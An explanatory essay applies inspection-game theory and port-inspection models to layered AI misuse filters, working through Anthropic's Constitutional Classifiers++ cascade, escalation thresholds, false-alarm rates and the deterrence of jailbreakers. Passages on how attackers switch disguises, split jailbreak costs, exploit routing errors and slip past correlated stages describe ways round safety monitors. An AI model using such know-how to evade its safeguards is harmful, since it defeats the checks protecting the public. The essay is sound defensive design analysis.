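A company may also be unsure whether attackers know its policy. In general this matters a great deal, and *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) gives an example. One player picks a row and the other picks a column, and each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

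| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move at once, the row player always does better with Top, so the column player picks Left and each gets 1. If the row player can commit to playing Top and Bottom half the time each, Left and Right are equally good for the column player. The row player gets 2.5 if the column player then picks Right, which the row player could ensure by playing Bottom slightly more often. But mixing is a poor choice against an opponent who has not observed the commitment.

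Korzhyk and colleagues proved that this conflict disappears in many security games, where a defender covers targets and an attacker picks one of them. Their result requires that a patrol able to cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. The defender's best strategy under commitment is then also an equilibrium strategy when both sides move at once, so the defender can use it without knowing whether the attacker is watching. Los Angeles International Airport meets the condition because each checkpoint or dog team covers one place, but air marshals do not because they must fly complete tours.

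In the experiments, the two kinds of strategy nearly always agreed, even when the condition failed. But they disagreed in a relatively large number of games when the attacker could hit several targets at once. Someone attacking an AI filter can try several topics and accounts at once, so the filter's designer should not count on the two strategies agreeing.

The defender also has to know the attacker's payoffs to calculate the best commitment. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that the simultaneous game requires even more, since the attacker must also know the defender's payoffs. Some newer models relax such assumptions. *Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources* (McCann and Dahan, 2025) models a game in which neither side knows exactly what resources the other has.

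### Adding false alarms

In the basic game, an examination never accuses a compliant user. Now let α be the test's false-alarm rate and β = 1 − d its miss rate.

Avenhaus considers arms control, where an inspector verifies that a state is keeping a treaty. At first both error rates are fixed, and the inspector only chooses whether to verify. Full compliance cannot then be an equilibrium. If the state always complied, verification would produce nothing but false alarms, and the inspector would stop. Provided that the test would deter the state if the inspector always used it, the state violates with probability

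v = 1 / (1 + S(1 − β) / (Fα)),

where F is what a false alarm costs the inspector and S is the loss that detecting a violation avoids. If S is 100, F is 1, β is 10% and α is 1%, the state violates about once in 9,000 occasions. The state's penalty does not appear in this formula either.

Avenhaus then changes the rules so that the inspector always carries out verification and credibly announces a false-alarm rate, α. Raising α makes the test more sensitive, which lowers the miss rate, β. The state complies if β is low enough. But false alarms also hurt a compliant state, so frequent ones make compliance less attractive, and β must then be even lower for the state to comply.

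The inspector's best choice is the lowest false-alarm rate at which the state is still willing to comply. A lower rate would invite violations, and a higher one would add false alarms without preventing more violations. At the chosen rate, the state is indifferent between complying and violating, but it complies in equilibrium.

The inspector also has to design the test. In the testing game of Avenhaus and colleagues, the inspector chooses a rule for raising the alarm, and the inspected party decides whether to commit a violation and, if so, how to disguise it.

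Once the inspector has fixed α and a violation takes place, both sides' payoffs depend only on β. The violator wants β as high as possible and the inspector wants it as low as possible, so their interests are directly opposed when the inspector chooses a test and the violator chooses a disguise.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, gives the inspector's best reply to any pattern of disguises. For each possible observation, the inspector divides its probability under a violation by its probability under compliance, then flags the observations with the highest ratios until the false-alarm rate reaches α. No other test with the same false-alarm rate misses fewer violations. In equilibrium, the inspector's test must be a best reply to the violator's disguises, so it must be a Neyman–Pearson test against them.

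An invented example shows how much the disguise matters. Among harmless requests, 1% contain feature X, another 1% contain feature Y, and 98% contain neither. An attacker can write in one of two styles. In the first, 80% of requests contain X, in the second, 80% contain Y, and in both, the other 20% contain neither.

If the inspector knows the attacker uses the first style, flagging X catches 80% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. But if the inspector always flags X, the attacker switches to the second style and the detection rate falls to zero. In equilibrium the attacker uses each style half the time. Both features are then equally suspicious, and the inspector flags each with probability one half. The false-alarm rate is still 1%, but the detection rate is only 40%.

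Now suppose the attacker gains 15 from success and loses 10 if caught, so that deterrence requires 60% detection. The inspector could reach this with a false-alarm rate of 0.75% if the attack style were known, but needs a rate of 1.5% when the attacker chooses the style. A designer who measures detection on a fixed collection of old attacks will therefore tend to underestimate how many harmless users the filter must interrupt to deter attackers.

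The 0.1% refusal rule in *Constitutional Classifiers++* also fixes α first, but includes no check that the resulting β is low enough to deter an attacker.

### Few inspections and many periods

Human reviewers can examine only a small part of a service's traffic, so the company has to decide when to use them. An early game by Dresher models this decision. An inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods, and the other player wants to break the rules once. That player sees each inspection and can count how many are left. An inspection in the same period as the violation always catches it and ends the game.

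*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) derives formulas for a more general version. The table applies them to a case with ten periods, one intended violation, a reward of 1 for success, and an equal penalty.

| Inspections available | Chance of inspecting in the first period | Violator's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 9% | 0.82 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.64 |
| 3 | 26% | 0.48 |
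| 5 | 40% | 0.20 |
| 9 | 50% | 0.001 |

An inspector with one inspection uses it in the first period with probability 1/11. If it is still unused, the probability rises to 1/10 in the second period, 1/9 in the third, and so on up to 1/3 in the ninth. If it is still unused in the tenth period, the inspector is certain to use it then. Waiting has value because the violator is safe once the inspection is used.

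In von Stengel's model, the violator can act several times and collect a different reward each time. For example, someone stealing nuclear material gains most from the theft that completes a bomb. The inspector's best inspection probabilities do not depend on these rewards or on how many violations have already succeeded, so an inspector who cannot see past successes can use the same probabilities. This would suit an AI company, which usually doesn't know which harmful requests got through.

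If the inspector can commit to the schedule, the other player complies as long as any inspections remain. A company should therefore avoid visibly using up its review capacity. Attackers may notice when bans stop, even though they cannot watch reviewers the way a factory manager can watch visiting inspectors.

Delayed review is also a problem because an attacker can benefit from a violation until someone discovers it. In another of Avenhaus's models, a thorough inspection at the end of the year always finds any violation, and the violator's gain grows with the time until discovery. Without earlier checks, a potential violator complies only if the penalty is at least a full year's gain. If we ignore false alarms, one well-timed interim check lowers the required penalty to 1/(2 − β) of that gain, where β is the chance that the check misses a violation. For a check that finds 80% of violations,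 the required penalty is about 56% of a full year's gain, and the best time for the check is 44% of the way through the year.

This model fits log reviews at AI companies only loosely. The reviews may miss some violations, and a user who wanted a single dangerous answer has everything they wanted as soon as they receive it. The model is a better fit for long projects that need the AI system's help for months.

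### How severe the penalty must be

The detection rate needed to deter an attacker depends strongly on the penalty. In a hypothetical case, an attacker who gains 10 from success and loses 1 if caught is deterred only if the detection rate reaches 10/11, or about 91%. If the loss is 90, a 10% detection rate is enough.

The difference grows when there are several places to attack. *Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds* (Deutsch, Golany and colleagues, 2013) shows that an inspector who divides a budget among sites can achieve full compliance only with enough resources to remove the profit from violations at every site at once. Suppose three sites offer an attacker gains of 10, 6 and 3, and one unit of resources makes detection certain at one site. If the penalty for being caught is 1, the inspector needs 0.91 + 0.86 + 0.75 units, or about 2.5, which is close to the 3 units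 needed to guard every site fully. Raising the penalty to 90 reduces the total to about 0.2 units.

A cost per attempt, c, also helps. With it, the detection rate needed for deterrence, 1 − T, becomes

(G − c) / (G + L).

| Gain | Loss if caught | Cost per attempt | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 91% |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 9% |
| 10 | 90 | 0 | 10% |
| 10 | 90 | 5 | 5% |

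If c is at least as large as G, the attacker stays away even without detection. When c is smaller than G, a small increase in c lowers the required detection rate more than an equal increase in L, because the attacker pays L only when caught. When the required rate is 10%, one extra dollar of cost lowers it about as much as ten extra dollars of penalty. When the required rate is close to 100%, an extra dollar of either has almost the same effect.

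In *Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight*, Haphuriwat, Bier and Willis (2011) asked whether the United States could deter nuclear smuggling without inspecting every container. Using estimates based on public data, they concluded that inspecting only some containers may be enough if the country can credibly threaten severe retaliation. Otherwise, it would probably have to inspect them all.

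Shan and Zhuang (2014), in *Modeling Credible Retaliation Threats in Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons*, reprint estimates that a successful attack would do $3 trillion of damage. In the model, this is also the smuggler's gain. Retaliation would cost the smuggler $2.98 trillion, leaving a net gain of $20 billion. Acquiring and smuggling one weapon would cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Retaliation after a failed attempt would cost the smuggler either nothing or $50 billion.

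For a single weapon, their condition for deterrence has the same form as the one above. The following results assume a smuggling cost of $1 billion and equipment that detects every weapon it scans.

| Retaliation after success | Retaliation after failure | Containers to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| $2.98 trillion | $50 billion | 27% |
| $2.98 trillion | None | 95% |
| None | $50 billion | 98% |
| None | None | 99.97% |

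With less accurate scanners, more containers must be inspected to deter the smuggler. If scanners find only half of the weapons, the required 27% becomes 54%, and in the other three cases even inspecting every container would not deter the smuggler.

The net gain of $20 billion is a small difference between two very large and very uncertain numbers, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Haphuriwat and colleagues found that their general conclusion held when they varied the parameters.

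A threat of retaliation also has to be credible. In Shan and Zhuang's model, the defender decides after an attempt whether to retaliate, and does so only if retaliating costs less than the reputation it would lose by backing down plus any public reward for following through. In their examples, the required inspection level was always 100% when retaliation after a successful attack was not credible.

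An AI company that can only close an attacker's account is in an even weaker position. The earlier attacker, who wants $10,000 worth of help and risks only a $20 account, will keep trying unless the filter stops at least 99.8% of attempts. Having to spend $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak would deter that attacker if they worked alone, but if a thousand people split the cost, the filter must stop 99.7% of attempts to deter them.

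The same formula also gives the largest gain that a particular filter can deter. With detection rate d, the attacker stays away if

G is less than (c + dL) / (1 − d).

The next table uses a $20 account and two invented costs per attempt.

| Detection rate | Largest gain deterred, $1 per attempt | Largest gain deterred, $100 per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $190 | $1,180 |
| 99% | $2,080 | $11,980 |
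| 99.9% | $20,980 | $119,980 |

A filter that stops 99% of attempts can deter someone who is curious or wants a minor favour, but not a criminal who expects to make $50,000 from a break-in. If the odds of success stay the same after each ban, that criminal will still find the next attempt worthwhile.

To deter more serious attackers, the company can improve detection or make attempts more expensive, for instance by verifying identities before granting access to the most capable models. Prosecution would raise L far above the price of an account, but only for attackers who believe the police can find them. The filter has to stop attacks from anyone who isn't deterred.

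## Order the stages and set their thresholds

The detection rate a layered filter can reach depends on how the designer combines its stages. The calculations are simplest if the designer treats the mix of attacks as fixed, so that each stage has one detection rate and one false-alarm rate at a given threshold. Real attackers shift towards whatever gets through, so the result is only a starting design, but it does determine which stage should go first and roughly where to set its threshold.

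### Confirming and blocking

Suppose a first stage detects 95% of harmful exchanges (a request and its answer) and flags 5% of harmless ones, while a second stage detects 90% and flags 1%. These figures are invented, and the arithmetic assumes that the stages make their mistakes independently.

One option is to block an exchange only if the second stage confirms the first stage's flag. The two stages' detection rates then multiply, as do their false-alarm rates, so the filter blocks 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of harmful exchanges and 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05% of harmless ones.

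The other option is to let either stage block on its own. A harmful exchange then gets through only if both stages miss it, so the combined miss rate is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%. The combined false-alarm rate is 5.95%, which is the sum of the two rates (6%) minus the share of harmless exchanges that both stages flag.

If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first escalates a share e of traffic, the average cost is

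c₁ + e × c₂.

Harmful exchanges are so rare that e nearly equals the first stage's false-alarm rate. With c₁ = 1, c₂ = 20 and a 5% false-alarm rate, the confirming arrangement uses 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 units of compute per exchange. If either stage can block, the second stage has to check the 95% of traffic that the first let through, which raises the total to 1 + 0.95 × 20 = 20.

| Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Cost per exchange |
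|---|---|---|---|
| Second stage must confirm | 85.5% | 0.05% | 2 |
| Either stage can block | 99.5% | 5.95% | 20 |

Using a second stage to confirm what the first one flags takes little compute and blocks fewer harmless users. But the second stage can't catch anything the first one missed, so the cascade's detection rate can't exceed the first stage's.

A filter can use both rules. The model's own training to refuse can block a request alone, while the classifiers behind it may have to confirm one another. If the model refused 90% of harmful requests and the confirming cascade above checked the rest, about 1.5% (0.10 × 14.5%) would get through. This estimate again assumes that the stages err independently, but a request that gets past the model may well be harder than average for the classifiers.

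Under the confirming rule, swapping two independent stages changes only the cost. Stage 1 should go first if

c₁ / (1 − e₁) is less than c₂ / (1 − e₂),

where e₁ and e₂ are the shares that each stage would escalate. Each side is the cost of clearing one exchange, meaning letting it go without further checks. In the example, the first stage clears an exchange for 1.05 and the second for 20.2. Reversing them would raise the average cost from 2 to 20.01. By the same rule, a stage that escalates nearly everything does not belong at the front even if it is cheap, because it clears almost nothing.

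### Where to put the first threshold

Lowering the first threshold catches more attacks but sends more harmless traffic to the second stage. If the whole filter's false-alarm rate is fixed, the designer must then raise the second threshold.

Another invented example shows how these effects balance. Scores for harmless exchanges follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 at each stage. Harmful exchanges score 3 points higher on average at the first stage and 4 points higher at the second. The filter may block at most 0.1% of harmless exchanges, and the costs are still 1 and 20.

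| Share escalated | First stage detects | Second stage detects, of those it sees | Whole filter detects | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | 99.7% | 75% | 1.2 |
| 5% | 91% | 97% | 89% | 2 |
| 10% | 96% | 95% | 91% | 3 |
| 20% | 98% | 92% | 91% | 5 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 87% | 87% | 11 |
| 100% | 100% | 82% | 82% | 21 |

At a 1% escalation rate, the first stage misses a quarter of the attacks. At 100%, it contributes nothing, and the second stage has to meet the false-alarm limit alone. Escalating everything costs seven times as much as escalating 10% and catches fewer attacks. The detection rate hardly changes for escalation rates between 5% and 20%, so a designer can choose a rate in that range based on cost.

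The bottom rows do badly partly because the second stage ignores the first stage's score. If it combined the two scores in the best proportion, escalating everything would detect 97% of attacks, and escalating 10% would detect about 94% at the same cost of 3. Discarding the first score after the escalation decision is wasteful because it has already been computed.

### Searching every order

With two stages, a designer can compare both orders by hand, but seaport inspections have more stages. *Algorithms for Port-of-Entry Inspection*, a project report by Roberts (2007), lists four tests for a shipping container: a check of the ship's manifest, a passive radiation reading, a radiographic image and a test that induces fission. An inspection plan for such tests is a decision tree in which each result determines whether inspectors release the container, open it or run another test.

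The number of trees grows very fast. A tree is either "release", "open", or one of N tests with a smaller tree attached to each of its two results. This gives

T(N) = 2 + N × T(N − 1)²,

with T(0) = 2. For four tests the total is 1,079,779,602, as Boros, Goldberg and colleagues (2010) note in *Optimal sequential inspection policies*.

In 2003, Stroud and Saeger of Los Alamos National Laboratory reduced this number with two requirements. Every test had to matter to the outcome, and a more suspicious reading could never make inspectors less likely to open the container. That left 114 rules for deciding which containers to open, and 11,808 trees that implemented them. For each tree, they searched numerically for the best thresholds.

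*Large Scale LP Model for Finding Optimal Container Inspection Strategies* (Boros, Fedzhora and colleagues, 2006) gives the details of the test case, which uses generic sensors and notional costs. Opening a container costs $600 and always reveals what is inside. The plan must detect at least 81.5% of harmful containers. Separation here means the distance between the average harmful and average harmless readings, in standard deviations.

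| Sensor | Separation | Cost per scan | Containers scanned in the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.37 for half of harmful containers, 0 for the rest | $0.32 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.53 | $0.92 | 100% |
| 3 | 2.9 | $57 | 14% |
| 4 | 4.6 | $176 | 2% |

The best tree cost $13.56 per container. Other trees applied the same rule for opening containers but ran the sensors in a different order. The 14 worst of these each began with sensor 3 or 4 and cost more than $148 per container, about eleven times as much.

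The winning rule mixed confirmation and blocking. Inspectors open a container if sensors 1 and 4 both read high, or if sensors 2 and 3 both read high along with either 1 or 4. Sensor 1 is cheap and discriminates well, but it cannot detect half of the harmful containers, so a rule that always required it to read high could detect only about 50%. The winning rule uses sensor 1 but also lets inspectors open a container without it, when sensors 2, 3 and 4 all read high. Similarly, if a text classifier works well in English but badly in other languages, its flag can speed up a decision to block, but blocking should not require it.

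Roberts's team varied the cost estimates and found that very few trees were ever the best. They had no theoretical explanation for this. If the same holds for AI filters, a designer can be fairly confident about the order of the stages even when the cost of a missed attack is little more than a guess. But the team could not enumerate the trees for more than four sensors.

### From trees to paths

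Boros, Fedzhora and colleagues got around that limit with a linear programme, a problem in which one maximises a weighted sum of unknown quantities while keeping other weighted sums of them within set bounds. Computers can solve very large problems of this kind.

They began by dividing each sensor's readings into ranges, such as low, medium and high. Then they stopped counting trees and counted paths. A path is the history of one container: the sensors it went through, the range each reading fell into, and the final decision to release or open it. For each path π, the unknown y(π) is the share of harmless containers that follow it. The unknowns have to satisfy these constraints:

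- The shares of all the paths add up to 1.
- Containers that reach a sensor split among its ranges in the proportions that the sensor produces. A planner can choose where a container goes next but not what the sensor will find.
- The average cost, which is the sum of each path's cost times y(π), stays within the budget.
- The share of containers passing through each sensor stays within its capacity.

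The quantity to maximise is the detection rate,

the sum of y(π) × b(π) / g(π) over all paths that end in opening the container.

Here b(π) is the probability that a harmful container produces the readings on the path, and g(π) is the same probability for a harmless one. Multiplying the share of harmless containers that follow a path by b(π)/g(π) gives the share of harmful containers that follow it. If 1% of harmless containers follow a path and a harmful container is 20 times as likely to produce its readings, then 20% of harmful containers follow it. Costs depend only on harmless containers because harmful ones make up less than one in a million.

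This is the same ratio as in the Neyman–Pearson lemma. In 2010, Boros and colleagues proved that an optimal plan applies the strongest available action to the readings with the highest ratio, then moves to lower ratios until the budget runs out.

The best solution is often a mixture of plans. Suppose one plan costs $10 per container and detects 60% of harmful ones, while another costs $20 and detects 80%. With a budget of $15 per container, a port can choose between the plans by coin toss for each container and detect 70% on average. If the budget is the only limit, an optimal mixture never needs more than two plans, and each limit on a sensor's capacity can add one more plan. The coin toss also makes it harder for a smuggler to pack for a particular plan.

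On the Los Alamos test case, the linear programme needed $16.75 per container to detect 81.5% when each sensor had a single threshold, fixed in advance where the harmful and harmless curves cross. Stroud and Saeger, who had tuned their thresholds, needed only $13.56. With seven thresholds per sensor, the linear programme's cost fell to $12.07, about 11% below theirs.

The 2010 paper then used finer thresholds and found an unmixed plan that cost $11.87. In this example, therefore, the saving came mostly from keeping more detail about each reading, and mixing added little. A reading slightly above a threshold and one far above it justify different next steps, but a yes-or-no result records them the same way.

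The largest version had 132,945 unknowns and took about half an hour to solve on an ordinary computer of the time. There were more than 10⁵⁰ possible trees, too many to list. The 2010 method computed the best plan for every possible budget in a few seconds.

A curve of detection against budget has a practical advantage over a single best plan, because finding that plan requires someone to first put a price on a missed weapon. Boros, Fedzhora and colleagues warn that people can adjust such prices until whatever budget they already have looks adequate. The curve shows how much more detection another dollar buys, and the people responsible can then debate whether it is worth the money. An AI company could draw the same curve with computing cost on one axis and add a second limit, on false alarms.

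The port models use invented sensor data. They also assume that sensors err independently and that opening a container always gives the right answer. AI filters have no equally conclusive check. If the last stage is a human reviewer who recognises 90% of harmful exchanges, a plan that would detect 81.5% with a perfect reviewer detects only 73%.

### The cascade in Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. In February 2025, Anthropic reported that the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, a statistically insignificant increase. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, describes how the company reduced the added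 compute in three steps.

Anthropic first replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier, because attackers had exploited the old answer classifier's lack of access to the prompt. The new classifier reads the prompt, then checks the answer in batches while the model is writing it, with the prompt always included in its input. Anthropic built it from Claude Haiku 3.5, a larger model than the old answer classifier, so compute use rose by half.

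When a filter checks an answer in batches as it appears, any check can stop the answer, so the repeated checks work like a series of stages that can each block alone. The chance of a false alarm therefore grows with the length of the answer, but more slowly than adding up the checks' false alarm rates suggests, because consecutive checks see much of the same text.

The second step was a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The second stage was based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the first was an internal model about a third as large and as expensive. Anthropic set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from its earlier tests, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. With c₁ at a third of c₂, the cost formula gives

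0.333 × c₂ + 0.10 × c₂ = 0.433 × c₂.

The first stage accounts for 0.333 / 0.433, or 77%, of this cost, which matches the figure in the paper. Even if the first stage had escalated nothing, the cost would have fallen by only 23%, so Anthropic needed a cheaper first stage to save more than that.

The third step was to use a linear probe. At each token (a word or piece of a word), the probe multiplies the model's internal activations by learned weights, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. The paper's estimate for an open model with 46 layers is about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

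Two changes to the training made the probe usable. First, Anthropic averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens, so one odd word cannot stop an answer. Second, it gave the most weight to the tokens where the probe's score was highest. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange usually begins with harmless text, so this weighting let the probe give a harmless opening a low score without a penalty. On stored attacks, the probe nearly matched the classifier based on Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

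In the final system the probe reads everything and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Haiku 4.5. The decision then rests on a weighted sum of the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The scores are log-odds, a scale on which 0 means a probability of one half. If the threshold for refusing were 2 (an invented value) and the classifier scored an exchange at 3, the system would refuse if the probe's score was at least 1.2. This rule is looser than strict confirmation because a very high score from one stage can make up for a moderate score from the other. Like the port plans with several thresholds, it keeps the information from the earlier stage.

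| System | Relative computing cost | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Setting c₂ to 64 on this scale reproduces both of the last two compute figures. The two-stage cascade then uses 0.433 × 64 = 27.7, and the probe-first system uses 0.055 × 64 = 3.5, with the probe's own compute counted as zero. This agreement suggests that the simple formula describes the real systems well. The fit is imperfect, because the paper also reports that the updated second-stage classifier alone cut the exchange classifier's compute to a third, which would put c₂ at 50. Newer models and more efficient software also contributed to the fall from 150 to 27.8, so the cascade accounts for only part of it.

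When the first stage uses almost no compute, total compute is proportional to the escalation rate. Halving the 5.5% escalation rate would halve the total, whereas halving the 10% rate in the two-stage cascade would have saved less than an eighth.

The paper compares the probe-first system's 0.05% refusal rate with the original system's 0.38%, but Anthropic's rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The probe-first system also refused slightly more than the two systems just before it. Anthropic measured the four rates at different times and on different models' traffic, so small differences mean little. The 0.05% figure comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on December 1, 2025, during which the classifiers ran in the background without blocking anyone. Human attackers had less success against the probe-first system than against the other three.

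Anthropic found that faults in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks even when the classifiers worked correctly. If a routing error in a cascade keeps an exchange from reaching the second stage, the exchange is effectively cleared, so a designer has to test the connections between stages as well as the classifiers.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that OpenAI's 2025 monitors for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 start with a fast classifier that determines whether content is about biology, and that only content on such high-harm topics goes to a second tier, which uses more compute. Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts instead. Recognising a topic is easier than recognising intent, so a topic filter may miss less. But its escalation rate cannot fall much below the topic's share of traffic, because it also escalates harmless content on the topic, such as students'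 biology homework.

### Why most flags are wrong

Even a flag rate of 0.05% produces 500 flags per million exchanges. If one exchange in a million is harmful, at most one of those 500 flags (0.2%) is correct. Anthropic measured the flag rate, but the share of harmful exchanges is an assumption because nobody knows the true figure.

The general formula for the share of flags that are correct is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)α),

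where π is the share of exchanges that are harmful (the base rate), d the detection rate and α the false-alarm rate. The base rate matters more than anything the designer controls. The table keeps the flag rate at 0.05% and assumes that the filter catches every harmful exchange.

| Harmful exchanges per million | Largest possible share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 2% |
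| 100 | 20% |

If one exchange in a million is harmful, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million for half of the flags to be correct. That is 500 times lower than the measured flag rate.

This makes human review expensive. A service with 10 million exchanges a day would produce 5,000 flags, of which at most ten would be harmful. Spending five minutes on each flag would take 417 hours a day, or 52 people working eight-hour shifts. Reviewers who see 500 harmless cases for every harmful one may also start to approve flagged exchanges out of habit.

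Another confirming stage helps a great deal because its false-alarm rate multiplies with the others. Suppose a third classifier detects 95% of the harmful exchanges that reach it and flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would reduce the 5,000 daily flags to about 59, of which about 16% would be harmful. The 1% is optimistic, though, because harmless exchanges that two stages have already flagged are unusually hard to tell from harmful ones.

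Reviewing accounts instead of single exchanges also raises the share of correct flags. If a harmless user sends 100 requests and each has a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, the chance of three or more flags is about one in 50,000. Attackers trigger flags much faster. Anthropic's count of attack attempts in its bounty programme included only participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, a hundred times the ordinary rate. But some harmless users trigger more false alarms than others. A virologist may set off the filter every working day, so repeated flags are a reason to review an account but not enough to justify a ban.

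### What to do with a flagged exchange

If most flags are wrong, the designer should choose the response with harmless users in mind. Suppose a response costs a harmless user F and prevents harm B when the exchange is harmful. It is worth using if the probability that the exchange is harmful is above

F / (F + B).

If refusing a request does 1 unit of harm to a harmless user and prevents 1,000 units when the user is an attacker, refusing is better than answering normally once the probability of an attacker exceeds 0.1%. Switching to a weaker model might do only 0.2 units of harm to a harmless user but still give an attacker a fifth of the help. The switch then prevents 800 units and is better than answering normally above 0.025%. Refusing instead of switching prevents another 200 units but does another 0.8 units of harm to a harmless user, so it is better only above 0.4%. With these invented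 values, the filter should answer normally below 0.025%, use the weaker model between 0.025% and 0.4%, and refuse above 0.4%.

One score can have several thresholds, each leading to a different response. The 2010 inspection model allows this because its results hold for more than two final actions. Whether switching to the weaker model is worthwhile depends on how much that model would help attackers. If it gave them nine tenths of the help, switching would reduce the harm by only 100 and would not be worthwhile until the probability reached 0.2%. Refusal would then be better than switching at every probability high enough to justify either.

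Claude Fable 5 is the clearest deployed example of the middle response. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that when the model launched in June 2026, flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry went to Claude Opus 4.8, as did suspected attempts to copy the model's abilities. The company said its checks fired in fewer than 5% of sessions.

That is much higher than the 0.05% reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, even allowing for the different units. If a session contained 20 exchanges, a 0.05% rate would affect at most 1% of sessions. The rate also varied by subject. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. An average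 over all users is therefore a poor guide to the rate in a particular profession.

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Fable 5 with its cybersecurity classifiers performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks. When Anthropic set the classifiers to block instead of falling back, Fable 5 made no progress on the cyberattack evaluations. Those tests included no attempts to evade the classifiers, so they show only that the classifiers detect undisguised attacks.

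A fallback can continue to affect harmless users after the request that caused it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and that the original request may then set off the checks again. Users can turn automatic switching off. A flag then pauses the conversation, and they choose whether to edit the message or send it to a weaker model.

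Anthropic also charges for requests blocked by its checks for biology, copying or frontier AI development before any answer appears. The company says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks. It raises the attacker's cost per attempt and therefore the deterrence threshold. Harmless users also pay when the filter is wrong, and Anthropic limits the charge to the categories with the fewest false alarms.

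False alarms also drive away Anthropic's customers. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). By September 2026, Anthropic expected some users to see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

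Delay is the most familiar response at ports, where every container sent for another scan waits in a queue. According to Roberts's report, shippers bear most of the cost of that wait, and a long enough delay could halt the whole port system. An AI company can hold an answer for the second or two that a larger classifier needs, and few people will notice. Holding it for a human reviewer could take hours, which is too slow for a conversation but may be acceptable for a rare and dangerous action or an application for wider access.

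Review after the fact avoids the wait but requires the company to keep records. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic, including business customers' traffic, to detect new kinds of attack and identify false alarms. It logs every time an employee looks at the data. All users lose some privacy, including the great majority whom no stage ever flags.

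## Check whether the stages miss the same attacks

The calculations so far assumed that the stages err independently, so their miss rates could be multiplied. The real joint miss rate is usually higher, because an attack that gets past one stage tends to be harder than average for the next to catch.

### The joint miss rate

Let m₁ and m₂ be the miss rates of two stages that check the same inputs, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The share of attacks that both miss is

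m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

When ρ is 0, a miss by one stage gives no information about whether the other will miss. When ρ is 1 and the two stages have equal miss rates, they miss exactly the same attacks. The table uses two stages that each miss 10% of attacks.

| Correlation | Both stages miss | Share of the first stage's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
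| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

If the two stages' misses have a correlation of 0.5, adding the second stage still nearly halves the number of successful attacks, but 5.5 times as many get through as you would expect from multiplying the stages' miss rates.

Stages can err together even if their designs have nothing in common. Suppose that 90% of attacks are easy to spot and each stage misses 5% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each stage misses 55%. Each stage then misses 10% overall. Even if the misses are independent within each group, both stages miss

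0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25%

of all attacks, the same as with a correlation of 0.25. Nearly all of these are hard attacks.

Correlations are harder to interpret when the stages have different miss rates. If one stage misses 10% of attacks and the other misses 2%, at most 2% can get past both, which caps their correlation (ρ) at about 0.43. A correlation of 0.4 looks moderate but is close to the worst case for this pair, so the joint miss rate is a safer guide.

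### Airport devices and cargo sensors

Kobza and Jacobson (1996) studied this problem for airports in *Addressing the Dependency Problem in Access Security System Architecture Design* and found no published results on it. They defined a measure of dependence between two devices' responses, derived its bounds, and examined how dependence affects false alarms and misses. They also extended the analysis to cascades and proposed using it to decide whether a new device is worth buying.

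Correlation between the stages' errors can help or harm, depending on how the stages are combined. In this invented example, each stage misses 10% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless requests, and the correlation applies to both kinds of error.

| Rule | Correlation | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either stage can block | 0 | 99% | 1.99% |
| Either stage can block | 0.5 | 94.5% | 1.5% |
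| Second stage must confirm | 0 | 81% | 0.01% |
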